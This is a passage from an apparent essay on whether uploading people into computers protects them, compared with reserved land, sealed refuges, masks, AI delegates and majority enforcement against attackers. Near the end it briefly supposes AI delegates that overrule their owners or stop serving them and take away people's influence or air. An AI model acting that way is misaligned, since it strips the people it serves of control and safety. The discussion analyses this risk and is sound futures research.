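Uploading could also change who decides how much protection biological people get. Suppose an uploaded woman in a country of 100 million voters doubles the number of her copies every week, and each copy can vote. After 27 weeks, her copies would outnumber all the other voters. The chips forecast for 2027 could run only about 5,000 faithful emulations, too few for this to happen, but a country would need a rule on whether copies can vote before emulations became cheap.

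*3. Uploading* proposes "One Upload, One Vote". An upload inherits the vote and legal rights of the biological person it came from. It shares that one vote and one set of rights with any copies it makes, and with the original person if she survived the scan. Copying therefore gives nobody more political power, and the number of votes depends only on how many people were born.

This rule works well for someone with two or three recent copies, but it produces strange results in a world like Hanson's. A thousand clans with billions of members each would have 1,000 votes in total, against billions for the people still in bodies, so almost all the workers would have almost no say. Copies that had lived apart for 50 years might also disagree about how to cast their shared vote.

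A commenter on the essay objected that most societies in history have kept large groups powerless. The author replied that advanced societies can't safely do this, because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. That reply is also an argument against giving billions of workers a tiny fraction of a vote each. The commenter wondered whether it applies to uploads, since whoever runs the computers can power troublemakers down or copy them less often. If operators have that much control, uploads would need legal protection even more than living people do, because they would be less able to defend themselves.

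Limiting uploads' votes would not limit their influence, because legal personhood (the standing to own property, sign contracts and sue) does not have to include a vote. Leggett (2021) notes that American corporations have many of a human's legal rights, including the right to fund political activity, without the morality that restrains most humans. An upload with a thousandth of a vote could own such a company. Voters may also disagree about which computers hold persons. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the experts' median estimate was that ten years after the first digital mind, 60 percent of citizens would believe that digital minds exist.

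The most difficult conflict is over resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than others lose. A moral theory concerned only with total welfare would sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could come close to this in several ways at once, by multiplying quickly, using few resources, thinking faster and perhaps feeling more pleasure. If the energy that sustains a human for one month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life when used for them.

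Shulman and Bostrom think most other moral views also face a version of the problem. Someone who believes only that the state should help those in greatest need would have to consider billions of digital workers who earn too little to keep running. If their numbers grew whenever support did, no amount of support would be enough. One alternative is to divide resources according to what each side could demand in a bargain, but they warn that this comes close to "might makes right". It would also protect living people only as long as they had something to bargain with.

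The energy needed to run one faithful emulation on present hardware could feed 190,000 people, so for such emulations the comparison favors biological humans. The argument for favoring digital minds applies to those that use far less energy, including most of the minds that competition would favor. Uploading was supposed to protect humans from rivals that need fewer resources, but it could create new rivals with a strong moral claim to the same land and energy.

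*3. Uploading* adds that uploads are no more trustworthy than the people they came from. Giving superhuman abilities to an ordinary selfish person would be dangerous, so it calls for a legal system run by aligned AI, more intelligent than any upload, to keep order. But if people had such an AI, they could ask it to protect living humans directly. Another commenter suggested that if nobody could align AI, people could edit and control an uploaded human instead, but admitted that this would be dystopian.

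### Guarding bodies and the land around them

The least disruptive protection is to reserve land where people can live much as they do now. This preserves families, weather and forests, and a later generation can reverse it. But borders don't stop air or germs, so reserving land does little more than keep people from being crowded out. The cost of reserving it stays close to fixed only if machines can expand elsewhere.

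Sealed buildings would protect people even if the outdoors became unlivable. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona, for two years. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than plants replaced it, and the oxygen level fell from 20.9 to about 14.5 percent before the managers pumped more in. Keeping a closed ecosystem in balance is hard, but a building with a power supply doesn't need one, because it can make oxygen by splitting water. Making the kilogram a person needs each day takes about a quarter of a kilowatt of continuous power.

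Growing food would take much more power. If crops under electric lamps stored 1 percent of the electricity as food, feeding one person would take about 15 kilowatts, and feeding eight billion would take about six times humanity's present energy use. But an emulation needs 28 megawatts, about 1,900 times as much as feeding one person. At a guess of $100,000 a person, housing everyone in refuges would cost seven or eight years of world output. Refuges for a million people would cost $100 billion, which is affordable now. They would make extinction much less likely, but they would not stop a blackmailer who threatened everyone else.

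### Masks that work against unknown germs

Vaccines need a known pathogen, while a good respirator filter stops particles whatever they carry. Reusable respirators cost around $30 each, so one for every person would cost $240 billion, or about 0.2 percent of annual world output.

Whether masks stop an epidemic depends on how many people wear them. Let *R* be the number of people each patient would otherwise infect, *e* the share of infections a mask prevents in its wearer, and *c* the share of people wearing one. The epidemic shrinks when

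*R* × (1 − *e* × *c*) < 1

If *R* is 10 and *e* is 0.95, nearly 95 percent of people have to wear masks. Fewer have to if masks also stop infected wearers from spreading the disease. Even so, people can't eat in a mask, and few would wear one for years. Stockpiles would give people time to make a vaccine, but they would do little against an attacker who released a new pathogen every few months or targeted crops.

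### AI delegates

Protecting people's bodies does not protect their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, systems that represent a person's interests faithfully and are fast enough to keep up with other AI. An emulation of the person could do this too, but delegates scale far better because many people can share one model, with only a short record kept for each person. An emulation's 1.7 petabytes describe a single brain, so other people can't share them.

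Suppose one copy of a large model on 8 to 16 chips can serve 100 people at once, and each person needs it a tenth of the time. Each copy could then serve 1,000 people, so eight billion people would need 64 to 128 million chips. That is close to all the chips forecast for 2027, but less than a millionth of the number needed to emulate everyone.

A delegate that follows its owner's every instruction will carry out her mistakes and may lose to rivals that make fewer. If it overrules her for her own good, it may win, but she is no longer the one deciding. Property also gives her less security than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth, since England's landed aristocracy started far ahead but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

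### A majority that forbids attacks

Christiano suggests a simpler protection, in which a majority forbids a minority from attacking. A bloc with 99 percent of the world's resources can inspect laboratories, control dangerous materials and punish anyone who makes threats, so it does not have to answer a plague by releasing another. Spending 1 percent of its resources on this would give the inspectors about as much as the rival has in total.

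The majority must act early, because anyone who only copies a rival's moves is always one move behind, and one successful attack may be enough. Suppose someone attempts one lethal plot every year and inspectors stop 99 percent of them. The chance of stopping every plot for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If masks, vaccines and sealed shelters contain nine in ten of the plots that inspectors miss, only one plot in a thousand succeeds, and the chance of a century without a successful attack rises to about 90 percent. Several imperfect defenses can do much better than one if the same failure doesn't defeat them all.

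Enforcement also has a political weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits, so they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A ban on engineered plagues should last longer than a ban on profitable automation because it costs honest businesses little.

### When protection is cheaper than change

| | Cost | Speed | Reversible | What it keeps of human life |
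|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading everyone | 1.6 million times the chips forecast for 2027 | decades, unless AI speeds it up | no, if the scan destroys the brain | wants and choices at best |
| Reserved land | whatever else the land could produce | at once | yes | nearly everything |
| Sealed buildings | about 15 kilowatts a person, plus construction | years for a few, decades for all | yes | bodies and families, without the outdoors |
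| Masks and vaccines | under 1% of a year's output to stockpile masks | months to a few years | yes | nearly everything |
| AI delegates | most of the chips forecast for 2027 | a few years, if people can trust the AI | only while people can dismiss them | bodies, but fewer decisions |
| Majority enforcement | perhaps 1% of resources | years, to reach agreement | yes, if it stays accountable | nearly everything, with less privacy |

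Counting only running power, a living person in a sealed building needs less than an emulation until emulations become about 1,900 times as efficient. That would take 11 halvings of their power use, or about 24 years at the rate supercomputers improve. Until then, moving people into computers increases the power needed to sustain them, so protecting them as they are is the better choice even for someone who values only those people's wants and choices. After that, emulation would save energy for everyone who accepted it, but those who refused would still need protection.

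Biological people would lose their protection if the AI delegates guarding them stopped serving them. Those AIs could take away people's influence or their air, and uploading wouldn't remove the risk, because the same AIs could control the computers that uploads run on. Protection also fails if the people who want it wait until they are a minority, since a group with 30 percent of the world's resources can't forbid much to those who hold the other 70 percent.

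Protecting people as they are could also fail if attack became so much easier than defense that no shelter could hold. Uploaded people would then have an advantage because they could be restored from backups. But a society that protected its biological people for 40 years could still offer them uploading afterward, while nobody uploaded by destructive scanning could get their living brain back.
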